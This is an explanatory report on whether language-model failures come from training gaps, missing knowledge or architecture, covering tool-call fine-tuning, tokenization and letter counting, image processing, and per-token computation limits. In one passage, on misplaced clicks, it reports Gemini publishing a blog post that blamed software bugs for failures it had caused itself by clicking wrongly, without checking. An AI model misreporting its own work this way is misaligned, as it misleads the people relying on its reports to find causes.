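The training failure in Santillana's larger security model is less well understood. Its developer had trained it on about six billion tokens, including many tool calls, in one phase. Afterwards, the probability that it would begin a reply with the marker that opens a tool call was still between about one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Santillana then trained it on a mixture of conversations, tool calls and reasoning about security, at a learning rate five times higher than in an earlier small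 retraining attempt. The probability of the opening marker rose above 99% after 2,202 steps, which took a little over three hours on one rented processor and used about a thousandth as many tokens as the failed phase.

The repaired model reproduced its training examples almost word for word, possibly from memory, but it passed only 53.6% of 238 prompts about items that hadn't appeared in training, compared with 42.8% for the smaller model. It also called tools too readily. When a prompt mentioned a security flaw or a command but needed no tool, the model avoided calling one only 17% of the time.

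It isn't clear which part of the new recipe worked. Santillana ran five more trainings with different data and learning rates, and all of them taught the model to write tool calls, so a varied mixture doesn't seem to have been essential. He thinks the earlier phase failed because it buried the tool calls in a broad mixture of other text. The evidence comes from one researcher working on one small family of models, and he had to repeat the repair after losing the original files. Still, it is enough to show that a very large amount of unsuccessful training doesn't prove that a model has an architectural gap.

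### When the model lacks the facts

Fine-tuning can also fail because the task depends on facts that the training examples don't contain. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes small models on its own by finding data, training a model, examining the mistakes and trying again. One of its tasks was to improve Llama 3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score rose from about 0% to 48.6% after nine rounds.

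The starting score was so low partly because this version of the model had never been trained to follow instructions and couldn't produce answers in the expected form. Fine-tuning fixed that. The agent attributed the remaining errors to how little a model of this size knows. This is plausible, because training on a question about the capital of Peru doesn't help the model learn who won a particular boxing match. It can answer the second question only if it stored the fact during its original training, and a small model has room for fewer facts than a large one.

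Nine rounds of training stalled at 48.6%. Many of the remaining failures are probably knowledge gaps, which the same model could fill with an encyclopaedia page in its context, although the stall is in a sense architectural because the small number of weights is part of the architecture. Atreja and colleagues don't report testing the model with such pages. Rerunning the failed questions with the right page supplied, and calculating the rescued share r, would show how many of the failures are knowledge gaps.

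The agent's other assignments show how much the form of the training examples can matter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same small model rose from 5.3% to 72.6%. The most useful change, training it on examples that included written reasoning, added 21 points. On a programming test, adding extra solutions written by a stronger model lowered a larger model's score from 96.9% to 94.5%. Across the assignments, the first round of fine-tuning achieved only 40–70% of the eventual gain, so a single round is a weak test of whether a weakness can be trained away.

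### When training fixes only part of the problem

One wrong answer can have several causes, and fine-tuning may remove one and expose the next. Once Nacar and colleagues had repaired their data, they trained a model with 270 million weights on about 41,000 Arabic requests and tested it on 5,079 others. Parse failures, in which the output isn't a tool call that a program can read, fell from 80.7% to 0.76%. Other errors became far more common:

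| Result | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Output that a program can't read | 80.7% | 0.76% |
| Hallucinated tool | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| Wrong tool chosen | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Right tool, wrong details | 5.4% | 20.2% |

Training probably didn't cause most of these errors. A program can't detect a wrong choice of tool in a reply it can't parse, so the parse failures had hidden the model's poor choices. After training, for example, the model sometimes checked air quality when the user had asked for a weather forecast, or converted currency when the user wanted to transfer money. Fine-tuning showed that the format errors came from a lack of training, but it didn't identify the cause of the other errors. Those might come from unclear tool descriptions, too little training or the model's very small size.

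In a further experiment, Nacar and colleagues trained the model to write a short piece of reasoning before each tool call, and it then chose the right tool in 99.2% of 240 test cases. If that result holds on the full test set, most of the remaining errors also came from gaps in training. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and 240 cases are less than a twentieth of the original test.

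*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use a chart's legend, the key that explains what each colour or symbol stands for. Qwen3-8B could usually read the legend itself (75.5%), but it was much worse at binding, which means matching a legend entry to the right line or bar (52.9%), and at reading off the value (43.6%). The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model mainly on binding and value reading, where it was weakest, and another on the same number of randomly chosen chart questions.

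| Measure | Before | Random examples | Examples aimed at weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Reading values | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning about the chart | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| Every step of a problem correct | 14.2% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| ChartQA, a separate chart test | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

The copy trained on random examples shows how much of the gain came from practice on this kind of question. Targeted training did better than random training on binding, where it removed about a third of the failures. On reading values, it removed only an eighth and was barely ahead of random training. It did worse than random training on reasoning, which had received less attention. Its half-point gain on ChartQA is too small to show much, although random training lowered that score.

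At least part of the binding weakness was therefore a training gap. The values are harder to interpret. The image processing may lose detail that the model needs to read a value accurately, in which case more chart questions would help little, or the small fine-tuning run may have been too short. Training on sets of several sizes would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy kept climbing as examples were added, the obstacle would be too little training, but if it levelled off well below 100% under several different training recipes, the image processing would become the more likely cause.

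### Combining the two tests

Trying both added information and fine-tuning shows more about a failure than trying only one. A failure that only added information fixes is a knowledge gap, and one that only fine-tuning fixes is a training gap. If either would work, putting the information in the context usually takes fewer resources.

Both fine-tuning and better instructions can reduce failures in summarization. Atreja and colleagues' agent tried to improve Qwen3-8B's summaries of news articles and dialogues. Fine-tuning on the news articles cut the average summary from 32.6 words to 21, closer to the target length for the test. On the dialogues, the most effective change was a better instruction, which asked for one to three brief sentences in the third person that gave the main outcome. The agent improved the instruction and the weights together, so the instruction's effect on its own is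 uncertain, but a new employee could have followed it.

A failure that neither test fixes might be architectural, or the experimenter might not have found the right text or training. Four-digit multiplication without written working would have belonged in this group if only standard fine-tuning had been tried, but Bai and colleagues fixed it by training the same model differently, so it is a training gap. The case for keeping copying with repeated tokens in this group is stronger because theory and experiment agree, but the evidence comes from prompting Llama and Qwen and fine-tuning a different model, GPT-2.

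| | Fine-tuning fixes it | Fine-tuning doesn't fix it |
|---|---|---|
| **Information in the context fixes it** | Summaries of the wrong length and style. Qwen3-8B improved with a more precise instruction and with training. | Trivia questions whose answers the model never stored. Llama 3.2-3B stalled at 48.6%. Supplying the facts would probably help, but this is untested. |
| **Information in the context doesn't fix it** | Finding the token to the left of another. Llama and Qwen stayed weaker on the left despite worked examples, and training GPT-2 removed the difference. | Copying long text with repeated tokens. Prompted models made errors at 500 tokens, and fine-tuned GPT-2 got worse beyond its training length. |

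## How splitting text into tokens hides letters from the model

Until recently, chatbots that could write working software gave the wrong answer to "How many r's are in strawberry?" The usual explanation is the tokenizer, which gives the model tokens instead of letters. But training must matter too, because models that all read tokens differ widely at spelling and counting letters. The failure is therefore not purely architectural.

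### What the model receives

Most developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, such as "e" and "r". That pair becomes a new token, "er", and the procedure counts again with "er" as a single unit. After tens of thousands of rounds, the vocabulary contains most common words as single tokens, along with fragments that the tokenizer combines to form rarer words.

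The splits depend on how often sequences of characters occur, so they often ignore syllables and differ between models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researchers' guide to language models, shows that models split even "strawberry" in different ways. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", which are entries 4210 and 17663 in its list. When a user asks how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", the model receives the question as a row of numbers that includes these two. The letter "r" on its own has a different number, say 81, and nothing about 17663 indicates whether "berry" contains an "r" or how many. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that 4210 contains one "r" and 17663 contains two, and it must then add them.

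### How a model can learn to spell anyway

Training text has many clues to spelling, such as words written out letter by letter, misspellings, rhymes and alphabetical lists. The tokenizer also splits related strings differently. For example, "berry" might be one token, while "berries" and the misspelling "bery" are each split into several shorter ones. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes models' knowledge of spelling to this variation.

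Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, measured how well four models with about seven billion weights had learned to spell. They tested each model on every token in its vocabulary that begins a word and has at least five lowercase letters. The model saw three examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and had to spell the new token the same way, with every letter right. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, and Amber 59%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two models have different vocabularies. But both are transformers that receive numbers instead of letters, so hidden letters alone can't explain Amber's much lower score.

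To find where the spelling is stored, the researchers then trained small classifiers to predict a token's letters from its vector before the first layer. For three of the four models, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but accuracy declined for each later letter. Classifiers that used the output of later layers were almost perfect. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy jumped a little under halfway through the layers. The model evidently works out most of a token's letters as it processes the text.

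Splitting text into tokens helps explain why models that spell well can still fail to name, say, the fourth letter of a word. When a model spells a word, each letter it writes becomes a token in its context, and the next letter gets its own forward pass. When it has to name the fourth letter without spelling the word out first, it must work out the spelling and find the position in a single pass.

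### How models do without writing out the word

CharBench tests this harder case. Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text, in equal numbers for each length, and turned them into questions whose answers a one-line program can check. The prompt told the model to reply with only the final number, so it could not spell out the word first. The study tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, all older than the current generation.

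| Task | Example (positions start at 0) | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first position of a letter | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last position of a letter | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |
| All four tasks | | 50.3% | 70.7% |

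Uzan and Pinter found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and whether models counted a letter in it correctly (−0.05 on average and 0.01 for GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1). If splitting words into tokens caused these errors, one might expect words with more tokens to be harder. The correlation with the number of times the letter occurred was much stronger (−0.31), with models tending to do worse when the letter occurred more often.

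GPT-4o tended to do worse at finding a letter's position when the letter was in a long token. Of the six properties, the length of that token had the strongest correlation with correct answers, at −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last. The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in correct answers. For the weaker models, the letter's position in the word was often a better predictor.

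These results don't rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because every word in the test went through one. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a comparison with visible letters by testing eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on dictionary words and random strings of the same lengths. A tokenizer has few multi-letter entries that match random strings, so the random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token and the words 3.2. The difference between the two was statistically significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Since random strings are much less familiar than words, their shorter tokens are the likely reason.

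Larni and colleagues also asked for the number of letters in each word. Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that were a single token to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. This seems to contradict CharBench, but the words with more tokens were also longer, and the researchers didn't control for length in this comparison. Length alone could explain much of the decline, since accuracy also fell with word length in CharBench.

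### Whether the model has the count and loses it

The 77% accuracy for counting one letter probably overstates the models' ability. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "one" would do well. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, removed this advantage by using equal numbers of words in which the letter occurs once, twice and three times. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights on 10,000 such questions and took the most probable next token as the answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

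Datta and colleagues then asked whether the models lacked the count or failed to use it. For each letter, they trained a simple classifier to predict the count from the vectors passed between layers, and tested it on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer, so some of the information had been lost between the two positions.

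Datta and colleagues followed the answer through the layers by converting each layer's vector into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. On questions the model got wrong, the last two layers widened the gap between the wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention step added about nine percentage points to this gap, and the small network after it added another eight. The researchers conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

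The evidence for the first half of that claim is weaker than it sounds. A classifier trained on a thousand labelled words for each count can combine traces of the letters in a way the model never does. The gap would also widen if the last layers settled on a default answer such as "1", without acting on the count in particular. Still, it is reasonably clear that the vectors contain enough information to work out the count and that the model doesn't use it.

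Two studies may explain why CharBench's models did better at counting letters than at locating them. Hiraoka and Inui tested which letter stood where and found little trace of a token's later letters in its initial vector. Datta and colleagues found good traces within the first few layers, but they tested only for letter counts. The studies used different models and classifiers, but a model could plausibly pick up which letters a token contains more easily than their order.

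Datta and colleagues call the failure structural because it persisted in models up to about four times as large and in versions trained to follow instructions. Neither change involved practice at counting letters, and the researchers didn't test fine-tuning. If the information reaches the last layers but the weights there fail to use it, better weights could use it, and the failure would come from training rather than the architecture.

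### What reasoning adds in newer models

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters. The tasks include hiding the middle digits of card and phone numbers, reading maps drawn in text, and comparing two "randomart" pictures, the patterns of symbols that some security software draws to represent a key. GPT-4 hid the digits correctly in 59% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%. On the picture comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.04 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

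GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways, so comparing o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort is a better guide to what reasoning contributes. On diagonal lines in the board game Gomoku, the model's accuracy rose from 42% at low effort to 97% at high effort. It used about 2,000 tokens per Gomoku problem at low effort and 13,000 at high. The records of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, show that it uses many of its reasoning tokens to split the input tokens into characters before working on them. In one case this went wrong, and R1 used over 12,000 tokens on a single row of the board.

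Reasoning models can still miscount characters. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on counting how often one character appears in a paragraph. OpenAI's o1 scored perfectly, but the other six, including DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Gemini, scored between 0 and 0.30. Small errors add up over a long count. A model that handles each character correctly 99% of the time would get through 300 characters without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

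In the SyntaxBench tests, reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B's scores on the four easiest tasks. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples, but raised it when the prompt included none. All eight models nearly always failed to extract the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, scored 6.75%.

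Evidence on the leading commercial models of 2026 is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in April that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". When the article's writer tried GPT-5.5, it got "strawberry" right but found only two r's in "cranberry", which has three. In Opper's *How many r are in strawberry*, a log of answers published by an AI vendor, Claude Fable 5 wrote out the letters and answered three, as did three other recent models. These are single attempts at a question that developers had good reason to include in training, so they are weak evidence of how often the newest models miscount letters in other words. None of the larger studies reports results with a code tool.

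### Remedies and who can apply them

An agent can learn to spell a word out before counting its letters. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) describes standing instructions in which Anthropic told its chatbot to count letters by "assigning a number to each" before answering. For "strawberry", the model would write s1, t2, r3 and so on, which puts each letter into the context separately. An agent could keep a similar instruction in its own notes. The method works only if the model spells the word correctly, and Amber would often misspell it.

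Running code avoids that risk. The model writes a short command such as "strawberry".count("r"), software converts its tokens back into characters, and the program counts those exactly. Uzan and Pinter mention running code and spelling words out as workarounds, though they didn't measure either. Larni and colleagues recommend code for extracting text by position. Code also uses far fewer tokens than a long chain of thought.

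Both methods depend on the agent recognising that a task involves letters. This is obvious in a question about "strawberry", but not in a text map where one token covers both a wall and the player. An agent that misreads the map and walks into the wall appears to have planned badly. Hou, Hu and Zhang warn that people easily confuse such errors with reasoning errors. If the agent only writes itself a note to plan more carefully, it will make the same mistake again. A useful note would be to load the map into a program that stores each character in its own cell.

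Other remedies change the weights and are usually up to the developer. According to Hiraoka and Inui, an earlier study improved models' knowledge of the letters inside tokens by fine-tuning them on that information directly. Hou, Hu and Zhang describe another approach, which varies the tokenizer's splits at random during training. The model might then see "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry" in one passage and as "str", "aw" and "berry" in another, and so learn what the pieces have in common. Training on too narrow a set of questions may teach the model the answer for one word instead of a method, which TechRadar suspects is the cause of the "cranberry" error.

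The most thorough remedy is a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the model receives every letter. Larni and colleagues cite ByT5 and CANINE, two models without conventional tokens that handle character-level tasks more robustly, but note that developers seldom deploy such models. One likely reason is the extra computation. With about three letters per token, as in the SyntaxBench words, a model that writes one byte at a time needs about three times as many forward passes for the same text.

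Newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying size. Hou, Hu and Zhang report that even these models still do poorly on character-level tasks. This may be because a patch, like a token, packs several letters into one vector, or because the models were trained little on such tasks. The result suggests that changing how a model processes text doesn't remove the need to train it on letters.

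### How much of the failure is architectural

The tokenizer is part of the model's design, and it does hide letters from the model, but each token has one fixed spelling. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, and a table of their spellings would be tiny next to eight billion weights. Just by learning to predict ordinary text, Llama learned most of the spellings that Hiraoka and Inui tested. Adding up the letter counts for the tokens in a word such as "strawberry" takes very little computation. Miscounting letters in single words is therefore best described as a training gap that the tokenizer makes harder to close, though it has easy workarounds. This would be wrong if models that had practised on the letters of every token still miscounted ordinary words.

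A model's mistakes about which letters are in a word aren't a knowledge gap, even though typing the word as separate letters may fix them. A model that can spell the word on request already has that information in its weights, and an employer doesn't have to tell a new clerk which letters a word contains.

Long counts can be hard for models even when spelling doesn't matter. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on counting items hidden in a passage. Without a chain of thought, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of items grew, even in short passages. With one, accuracy stayed high over a wider range of counts but still fell in long texts. A byte-level model would probably have the same difficulty counting the r's in a whole page in a single pass, because it too does a fixed amount of computation before it answers.

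## How image processing loses detail, and which visual errors can be repaired

A model that accepts images must also convert them into vectors, and this conversion has more stages than splitting text into tokens. Its effects showed up early. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of questions about simple pictures that, according to the paper, a five-year-old could answer. The questions need almost no background knowledge, and people don't naturally describe such pictures in words, so a strong language model has little advantage. The models did poorly. Toner gave a similar example in her talk. The best models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice, which Toner thought her three-year-old could probably do within a year.

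Developers have since replaced those models, but the 2024 paper's explanation still matters. It attributed the errors to the language model's failure to turn detailed visual information into correct answers. If that is right, the detail survives the conversion, and better training could teach the model to use it.

### From pixels to vectors

Suppose the accounts agent receives a screenshot of a scanned invoice, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The software may first shrink the image to save computation. It then cuts the image into square patches, each of which usually becomes one vector:

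number of patches = (width × height) / (side of a patch)²

The screenshot divides into about 2,645 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. If the software first halves the screenshot's width and height, it divides into about 661 patches, and a digit that was 12 pixels tall is now 6. At that size, a 3 and an 8 may look the same, and no later step can recover the difference.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual design after this point as an image encoder, a small adapter and a language model. The encoder is usually a transformer in which the patches exchange information through attention. The details its vectors keep depend on its training. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learned by matching pictures to captions, which rarely mention details such as where two lines cross. The adapter is usually a single layer that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language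 model uses. It can also lose detail, especially if it merges neighbouring patches.

The language model then processes these vectors much as it processes tokens. In most current models, the picture comes before the question, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The picture's vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. A person counting crossings can look at the lines again with that question in mind, but such a model has to rely on vectors computed without it.

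Some newer models have no separate encoder and give the patches almost directly to the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measures what the encoder contributes by checking how well a model predicts the text that accompanies an image. L is the loss, the same measure of improbability that fine-tuning reduces. The researchers compute it with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain uniform image:

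L(uniform) − L(real) = [L(uniform) − L(shuffled)] + [L(shuffled) − L(real)]

The first bracket measures what the model gains from overall properties that survive shuffling, such as the mix of colours, and the second measures what it gains from the layout. On shuffled images, models with and without an encoder had almost the same loss for five of six image types, so the encoder's advantage came from using layout, above all to read text inside images. An agent that processes scanned invoices needs this ability. Models without an encoder, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, can acquire it, but in the researchers' own experiments it improved slowly with training and mostly didn't improve with model size.

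### Two tests for finding where the detail goes

One way to test whether a visual error comes from faulty reasoning is to replace the image with an exact description. Suppose a picture shows two lines made of straight segments. The blue line has height 1 at the left edge, 6 in the middle and 1 at the right edge, and the red line has heights 4, 3 and 4 at the same positions. If a model says that the lines cross once, the experimenter asks again with these six numbers instead of the picture. Blue starts below red, is above it in the middle and ends below it, so the lines cross twice. If the model now answers correctly, it can do the reasoning, and its mistake came from somewhere between the pixels and the reasoning.

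This test can mislead in both directions. The description can make the task easier, because the six numbers already contain the result of examining the picture, and a description often also settles what the user meant. But text can also be harder. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) uses models from the Qwen and Pixtral families because they did better on the image version of a task than on the text version. So a model that fails on the description may still be capable of the reasoning.

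The other test takes the answer directly from the encoder's vectors, without the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) uses it on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. In a matching task, the model must say which of four marked candidates corresponds to a reference point. A program can answer by comparing the encoder's vector at the reference point with the vectors at the candidates and choosing the most similar. If the program succeeds and the full model fails, the encoder has kept the necessary detail and a later stage has lost it or failed to use it. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) narrows down which stage is responsible by training small classifiers on the outputs of the encoder, the adapter and the language model.

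In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues found that the full models did much worse than their own encoders and often little better than guessing. They then ran three tests to find out why. The first showed that visual information stayed accessible throughout the model, so it was not being lost along the way. In the second, to check whether the wording of the question was at fault, they added up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them for the task. This helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after one to five vectors. In the third, they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately. Training the language model improved performance most, and also did the most to correct the model's bias towards particular multiple-choice answers and to improve its attention to the image.

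Much of the weakness therefore comes from gaps in training. The researchers tested open models from 2025 or earlier and don't claim that the finding holds for the leading commercial models.

### How often the model has the answer and doesn't use it

Veikherman and colleagues estimated what share of a model's errors arise this way. They asked two open models with seven billion weights each, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. A model might, for example, say that a red traffic light is green.

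Their probe uses the vectors for the part of the picture that contains the object. It converts each layer's vectors into word scores, as Datta and colleagues did for letter counts, and calculates how many competing colours rank below the correct one. A small classifier combines the results from all layers to determine whether the vectors contain evidence for "red". Another classifier tests for evidence of a traffic light. The probes detected both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

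A probe can also report evidence that isn't there. To allow for this, the researchers ran it on altered images in which the object was harder to make out, and used the result to calculate a minimum:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share where the probe finds nothing) / (share where it finds nothing in the altered images)

The probe found no sign of the visual evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. According to the published estimate, LLaVA had encoded the evidence in at least 77.5% of its errors. That minimum implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the same cases after the images were altered, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.69 is about 0.77. The minimum for Qwen was 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the altered images are a cautious substitute for images whose evidence the model failed to encode.

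A further experiment supports the probe's findings. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the part of the picture with the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. But the models were small, and colour, material and shape are easy to name, so the result may not carry over to small print or line crossings, where the encoder could lose more detail.

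*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better with things they can name than with unfamiliar shapes, even when their internal vectors hold enough information about both. The researchers think that models match names instead of comparing pictures. When they taught models arbitrary names for new shapes, most of the gap closed. Reliance on names may also explain why Fu and colleagues' results differ from those of *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025), which found that the language model can largely make up for weakened visual vectors. Takishita and colleagues tested for semantic information, the kind that captions contain, while Fu and colleagues tested depth and matching points, which language has few ready words for.

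A model can also answer from what it already knows instead of from the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on classic optical illusions and on versions altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Many models gave the same answer to both, so a high score on the classic illusions may come from memory. The paper lists low resolution and training that never required a model to change its answer when the picture changed as possible causes.

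### Misplaced clicks and other visual errors at work

Toner's talk includes a case from AI Village, a website on which leading models use computers to pursue a shared or competing goal. After a round in which the models sold merchandise, Google's Gemini wrote a blog post complaining of technical bugs, such as a publish button that didn't respond. According to an editor's note, Gemini had caused all but one of these problems by clicking in the wrong place.

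To click a button, an agent that works from screenshots must convert the button's position in the image into coordinates. If the software has halved the image's width and height, a ten-pixel error in the smaller version becomes twenty pixels on the real screen. Nobody has shown that this happened to Gemini, and its language model may have misused a good image. Its second mistake, blaming the shop's software, is easier to classify. The screenshots showed that its clicks had no effect, but it never tested whether it had missed. It seems to lack training in checking its own work, and blaming the software would mislead anyone who relied on its report to find the cause.

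Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how often perception causes failure in *EgoUseBench*, which tests agents on requests from people wearing smart glasses, such as adding the tortillas in front of them to a shopping cart. They wrote 200 tasks in three versions. In one, the agent received the final requirements as text. In the others, it had to work out what the user meant from video, which it received either all at once beforehand or bit by bit as it worked. A model labelled each failure by the earliest uncorrected mistake, and a person decided the uncertain cases. A mistake counted as perception if the agent relied on a visual property that did not match the video.

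| What the agent received | Average success, six models | Perception errors among labelled failures, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements as text | 86.1% | 0 of 82 |
| Video beforehand | 64.2% | 33 of 262 (13%) |
| Video during the task | 63.4% | 33 of 260 (13%) |

The text version is close to a description swap. It rescued 61% of the failures that occurred with video (r = 61%), but perception accounts for only a small part of that improvement. Across the four models, the video version produced 180 more labelled failures than the text version. Of these, 103 were intent errors, in which the agent typically settled on an object before it was clear which one the user meant. Another 37 came from choosing the wrong item on the website, and 33 came from perception. In one task, the user wanted the candy next to a blue bag that had candy on both sides, an ambiguity that the text version removes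 but better vision wouldn't.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing perception alone. On 30 tasks in which the scene changed, the researchers gave the models the video and an alert about the change, with or without checked descriptions of the scenes. Adding the descriptions helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash complete two more tasks and Kimi K2.6 one more, but didn't help GPT-6.1 Terra complete any more. The descriptions also caused some errors in which DeepSeek chose a newly visible object instead of the one the user had asked for.

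Terra, the strongest model, made only two perception errors in 200 tasks when given video beforehand, compared with 14 for DeepSeek. These are minimum figures, because about a quarter of the four models' failures had no label. With each screenshot, the agents also received the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons and fields, and they could choose an element by its identifier instead of aiming at it. Gemini may have lacked this help.

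Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of nine models in *LiveGeo*, a test of finding places and planning journeys in six simulated cities. When the city didn't change during the task, 82.5% of the failures fell into four categories that concern how agents search for, check and combine evidence. The other 17.5% includes errors of visual perception, spatial reasoning and bias towards famous landmarks, so the share for perception alone must be smaller. But few of these tasks depend on pictures, since only 132 of the 1,088 ask the agent to identify a place from clues, which can be street views or text. The researchers sorted failures in cities that change during the task into different categories, none of which covers perception.

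Results on both benchmarks suggest that perception causes perhaps an eighth of failures, or fewer, in agents that can get most of what they need as text. Perception would probably cause a larger share in an agent that has only screenshots, such as one using an old accounting program.

### Which visual errors can be repaired

Fine-tuning repairs errors in which the model has the detail but doesn't use it. Fu and colleagues' experiment and the invented names for shapes are the clearest cases. *A failure of Imagination* suggests that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can also help models use what they know from images when a task arrives as text. Some chart and diagram errors are harder to repair. In the LegendBench experiment, fine-tuning improved a model's ability to match legend entries to lines much more than its ability to read values. Training might also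 repair some of the encoder's errors, since its weights can be trained too.

Other errors disappear when the agent changes what it gives the model. For small print, the obvious change is to crop the image. If the agent submits the quarter of the invoice that contains the total as a separate image, the software may not need to shrink it, in which case the digits keep their 12 pixels. Cropping also removes other content that might draw the model's attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar effect inside the model by masking attention to focus it on the relevant region. This raised accuracy in four families of models without training, but it requires access to the model's internals.

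Models sometimes recognise an image's content better when the image is smaller. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on images that hide a word or object in a larger pattern, which people find by squinting or stepping back. In one example, models recognised the hidden content when the image took up 6 or 10 tokens but missed it at 666, because the fine background detail dominated. An agent therefore can't rely on always enlarging images.

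A text interface lets an agent avoid working from images. The agent can query a ledger instead of reading a screenshot of it, and select a button by its identifier instead of estimating where to click. Many companies' programs have no such interface, though, and a scanned invoice or a photograph of a damaged delivery has no text version until a person or a program reads it.

Cropping can't restore detail that the camera didn't capture, and in the tortilla example the video shows only part of the package. Cropping also helps less when the answer depends on distant parts of a picture, as in tracing one cable through a wiring diagram. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tests leading models on this kind of reasoning and suggests that they may examine an image only briefly, then rely on their understanding of language. If so, more training might help, but it is hard to tell from a model's answers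 whether it didn't examine the picture closely enough or can't process enough of it at once.

An agent could learn the workarounds from experience more easily than anything else, because a few lines in a skill file can describe them. For example, the file could say that if a button doesn't respond after two clicks, the agent should enlarge that part of the screen or use the keyboard before reporting a fault. The next screenshot shows whether the click worked, so the agent gets feedback without help from a person. But it has to interpret the feedback correctly. If Gemini had written notes from its own account of events, it would have recorded that the publish button was broken, and later sessions would have avoided a button that worked.

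A general note telling the model to look more carefully would probably achieve little, since even Fu and colleagues' tuned vectors, which can take values that no words produce, helped only slightly. If the problem is in the weights, the operator has to update them. Some of the training examples can come from the job, such as clicks that worked or invoice totals that later matched the bank's records.

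When the picture doesn't contain the answer, the agent can still learn to ask the user. Chen and colleagues examined 78 successful runs on tasks where the user's request was ambiguous. In 69 of them, the agent made its final choice while at least two readings of the request were still possible, so it succeeded partly by luck. In the candy task, four agents put the right candy in the cart, but only Terra had asked which side of the bag the user meant.

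## What a fixed amount of computation per token rules out

A model can receive every letter and pixel it needs and still fail because the answer takes more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform, as in the shell game. The questions a model has to work through in writing depend on how many of these steps fit into one pass.

### Why a longer question doesn't get a deeper computation

Each layer works only with the results of the layer below, so a step that needs the result of another step usually has to happen in a higher layer. If the model has worked out by layer 5 where the ball is after the first swap, the result of the second swap appears in layer 6 at the earliest, and the third in layer 7. A longer list of swaps gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel, which increases the total arithmetic but not the number of dependent steps the model can compute in sequence.

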